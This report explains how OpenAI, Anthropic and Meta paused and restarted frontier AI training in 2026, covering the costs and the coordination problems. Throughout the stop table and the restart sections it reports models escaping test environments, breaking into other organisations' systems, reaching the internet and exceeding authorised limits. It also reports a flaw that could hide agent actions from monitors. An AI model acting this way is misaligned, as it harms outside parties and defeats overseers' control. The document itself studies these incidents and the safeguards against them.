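Perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect better methods as well as more chips. But it changes very little between large models. Under the public scaling formula in the previous section, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers perplexity from about 7.1 to 6.9, or 3%. Two companies' figures could easily differ by more than that because they test on different text or divide it into tokens differently.

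OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models to encourage a common standard, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody else can check them. It also left open who would enforce the limits. A regulator could make the values comparable by giving every company the same hidden text and scoring each model by the character rather than the token, but gains from reasoning would still need separate tests.

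## How companies stop, delay and restart training

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their most capable models, and Meta delayed a release. Most stops affected one kind of work and lasted a few weeks, while other research continued. The companies wrote their own conditions for restarting. A stop of several months would be much harder, because companies would still have to pay for contracted machines and competitors may keep training.

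### The stops of 2026

| Company and work | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet | Agents broke into another company's systems during a test | Limited use resumed "fairly quickly" | A check of each job |
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | The same incident | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
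| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Signs of critical cyber capability | From 7 August; many jobs still waiting on 18 August | A move to a more secure environment |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The incident and the signs in Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, and no internet access during training |
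| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | From 28 September | No new date reported |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Models broke into other organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks for the RL environments | Anthropic added systems that block escape attempts |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January | Enough progress on security and alignment |
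| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weaknesses in detecting misuse | Still in force on 30 November | Better detection of misuse |
| Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence is best for OpenAI's summer stops, which the company described in posts on 18 August and 1 September. The last row is based on a remark Zuckerberg made in September, reported by ETV Bharat. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

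### What set off the stops, and who ordered them

Most of the stops came after a model escaped from a test or training environment. Companies had relied on these environments to keep models away from real systems, so one escape cast doubt on every job that used a similar setup.

OpenAI says Astra had no part in the July attack. The company stopped some work on the model because early tests suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

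In its latest delay, which did not follow an incident, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, according to an essay that Amodei published on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic delayed mainly because it had decided that it could not yet provide the alignment these models needed, or the security needed to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned delaying a new model's initial training by more than a month to protect it against theft, which is probably the same delay.

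Anthropic's safety framework probably did not require it to postpone training the new model. One of the framework's conditions for a mandatory delay is that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). But another condition is that Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors, and Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

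The announcements rarely identify who made these decisions. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or his appointee, but the company uses only "we" in its posts. No one has reported that a board, trustee or regulator ordered any of the stops. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that the government had not asked for the delay.

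When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By OpenAI's account, the pause depends on staff, although press coverage had suggested it was automatic. The teams do not have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run, even though a false alarm could waste millions of dollars of machine time.

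### Which work stopped and which continued

OpenAI's first response in July was to stop its most capable models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

The longer stops mainly affected RL, in which a model often practises with software tools and can use them to carry out attacks. OpenAI could therefore remove much of the immediate danger by stopping RL, without stopping all other work. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in August.

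Anthropic had a security reason to postpone pre-training. A thief can copy a model's weights while it is being trained, so a company worried about theft needs to secure its machines before training starts.

A stop can also hold up safety research, because researchers need to run the same models to study them. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment jobs to its more secure environments first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. At Anthropic, dozens of engineers moved from improving models' capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its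 internal systems.

Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay. Amodei says they will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. If researchers use the six weeks to find a more efficient training method, the next model could be less than six weeks late, or six weeks late but better.

Anthropic also bars a model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days after its training, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a company would otherwise build a successor every six months, and the new model's help would matter from the first day, a 14-day wait would add at most 8% to each cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add a third to a half. UNN attributes the 14-day period to investors' demand for quick releases. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

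### What allowed OpenAI to restart

By the end of August, OpenAI had new requirements for isolating jobs from each other and from the internet, and had extended its monitoring. It also had encouraging results from testing Astra. In a simulation based on the July attack, Astra never targeted the surrounding security systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. If the hold began when OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, the largest run was stopped for about five and a half weeks.

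About three weeks after the restart, another model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had said in August that it had only begun introducing its stronger network controls, so the affected run may not have had all of them. Still, the August requirements, or the way OpenAI applied them, had not blocked every route to the internet.

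OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could not have known that training had resumed.

The October terms are stricter than those of August. After the July attack, OpenAI had reduced the connections a model could use to reach the internet, but it kept some for collecting measurements, logging and checking identities. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to "conduct frontier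 model training with no internet access" until it has adequate safeguards.

This condition is better than a promise to monitor more closely, because an auditor can check whether a connection exists. Agents could still escape, because OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between internal systems, and more such flaws may remain. However, OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

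Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October on their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

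### What a pause costs

A company with take-or-pay contracts owes the same amount during a pause as before it. Anthropic must give 90 days' notice to leave even its most flexible large contract, and all the 2026 pauses of known length were much shorter than that. The cost of a pause therefore depends mostly on what else the company can do with the machines.

Suppose a hypothetical company pauses training for a month and a half while paying $3 billion a month for the machines it had reserved for that training, or $4.5 billion in total. Suppose also that the machines it moves to customers earn just enough to cover their cost, while the rest sit idle.

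The pause also delays the next model. Suppose that model would have added $1 billion a month in income, after running costs, for the year before its successor replaced it. If it arrives a month and a half late and the successor still arrives on the original date, the company loses $1.5 billion. If some customers sign with a rival in the meantime and this reduces the remaining $10.5 billion by 5%, the company loses about another $0.5 billion.

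| Capacity moved to customers | Cost of idle machines | Cost of delay against rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Half | $2.25 billion | $2 billion | $4.25 billion |
| All | None | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A company with customers waiting might do better than this. If each dollar of inference brought in three dollars of revenue, as in Amodei's example from February, moving half the machines to inference would bring in $6.75 billion, more than enough to cover the whole $4.5 billion bill and the delay. The company would make money from the pause at first, and its investors might not notice a problem until the next model was late. But it could do this only while it had unmet demand at its usual prices. It would also lose some of the benefit if, like Anthropic in November, it had stopped releasing new models.

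The actual pauses probably left far less capacity idle than $3 billion a month. Astra trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If a two-week pause idled 100,000 of them, and each cost $3 an hour, the waste would be:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $3 ≈ $100 million

That is about 0.2% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the July attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also used a lot of compute for the agents that tested its defences in September, so some of the compute freed by a pause can be used for the testing needed to end it.

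Meeting the conditions for restarting, such as monitoring, can cost more than the pause itself. If $1 billion of the $3 billion a month is spent on inference that needs monitoring, OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20% adds $200 million a month. A two-week pause with half of the machines idle costs about $700 million, and the total cost of monitoring would exceed that after three and a half months.

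### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling when developers may build more capable models. According to AI Futures Project, the letter called on governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the letter as a call to prepare for a pause, which is a more modest request than an immediate one. Some employees wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

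Two companies considering a pause can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. If both are like the company in the illustration, one that pauses alone loses $2 billion to delay and some customers to its rival. If both pause, neither loses customers to the other, and both have time to make their models safer. But each would gain more by continuing while the other paused, so neither can rely on the other to stop. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this is why AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once.

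A pause also carries a commercial risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a mismatch between its fixed infrastructure costs and customers who can leave. If a pause led customers to leave, Anthropic would lose revenue at once and still owe its suppliers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behave as badly as those in the July attack but are more capable could take over machines across the internet. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

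Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support because they may be legally difficult.

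OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that a company cannot do so. Both had selfish reasons to slow down. A company whose model breaks into someone else's systems can lose customers and face lawsuits, so it will pay for some safety work whatever its rivals do. It has less incentive to prevent harm that would fall mainly on other people, because it bears the full cost of prevention but gets only part of the benefit.

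Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are so close together. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half of the lead. The shorter of the periods he thinks would greatly reduce the risk is one year, nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. One company can stop to repair its training systems, but it would probably fall far behind if it spent a year on alignment research while the others continued.

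A company can also influence its rivals by going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

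Google's behaviour is evidence against a strong effect. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company saw early signs of AI improving itself. Google may have met high safety standards without a public pause, but it did not copy Anthropic's freeze on new releases.

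### What a joint slowdown would require

US competition law treats a pause that companies agree on together differently from one that a company decides on alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so there is little risk, according to the legal publication Lawfare, even when public pressure leads several companies to pause. The risk grows as companies make firmer commitments to each other.

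The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the result and pause work on similar models. They would then investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume work once they met safety thresholds they had defined. In July, such a scheme could have stopped comparable training at several companies, and OpenAI alone would not have set the terms for restarting.

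Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an antitrust case may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public, and examines how US policy could allow such cooperation. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. The AI Futures Project now thinks starting with domestic rules may be best, although its scenario for a global slowdown begins with an international agreement.

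In the same illustration, companies that all paused together would avoid most of the $2 billion cost of falling behind rivals. But they would all have spare machines at the same time, and competition for customers might lower prices. A company that would lose $2 billion by pausing alone and moving all its machines to customer work might find customers for only half of them in a joint pause, and lose $2.25 billion. Coordination therefore helps most when customers across the industry are waiting for capacity, as they seemed to be in 2026.

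### Objections to slowing down

Some people oppose pauses in training because of the economic effects. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth depends on those shares. A long slowdown could hurt many people who have no connection with an AI company. But this objection is much stronger against a year-long stop than against a six-week delay, and investors would also lose heavily if an AI system caused a disaster.

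American companies and policymakers also worry about giving the lead to China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He estimates that US models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, so a unilateral American pause of a year or two could erase that lead. He would therefore keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking an agreement with China. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger, which would leave more room to slow down.

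Zuckerberg thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, and ETV Bharat reports that he cited Meta's delay of Muse. On this view, each company can hold back a model when it sees a problem. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since it acted on the early signs in Astra without a law requiring it to. But in July and September OpenAI stopped only after a model had got out, so a company relying on its own judgement may act too late to prevent the first accident.

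Others distrust the people who would run a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told critics of the industry to look at the regulator. He argued that it would hold enormous power over AI and that Amodei's plan did little to keep its officials honest. He also fears that large companies would help write rules that only they could afford to follow. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece in Hot Air, argues that Anthropic would gain control over its competitors because many safety organisations have financial and personal ties to it. The piece exaggerates by treating the whole field as Anthropic's creation. A government could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators itself and barring those with a financial interest.

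Anthropic would also keep its existing sales during an industry-wide pause. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to favour a pause by its competitors. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since a pause protects whoever has the best product when it starts. But Anthropic delayed its own model before any law required its rivals to do the same, which a company interested only in holding them back would have had no reason to do.

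Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticises Amodei for asking for too little. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it, since the fear of China would then no longer apply. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely now, or how the company would recognise that it could not.
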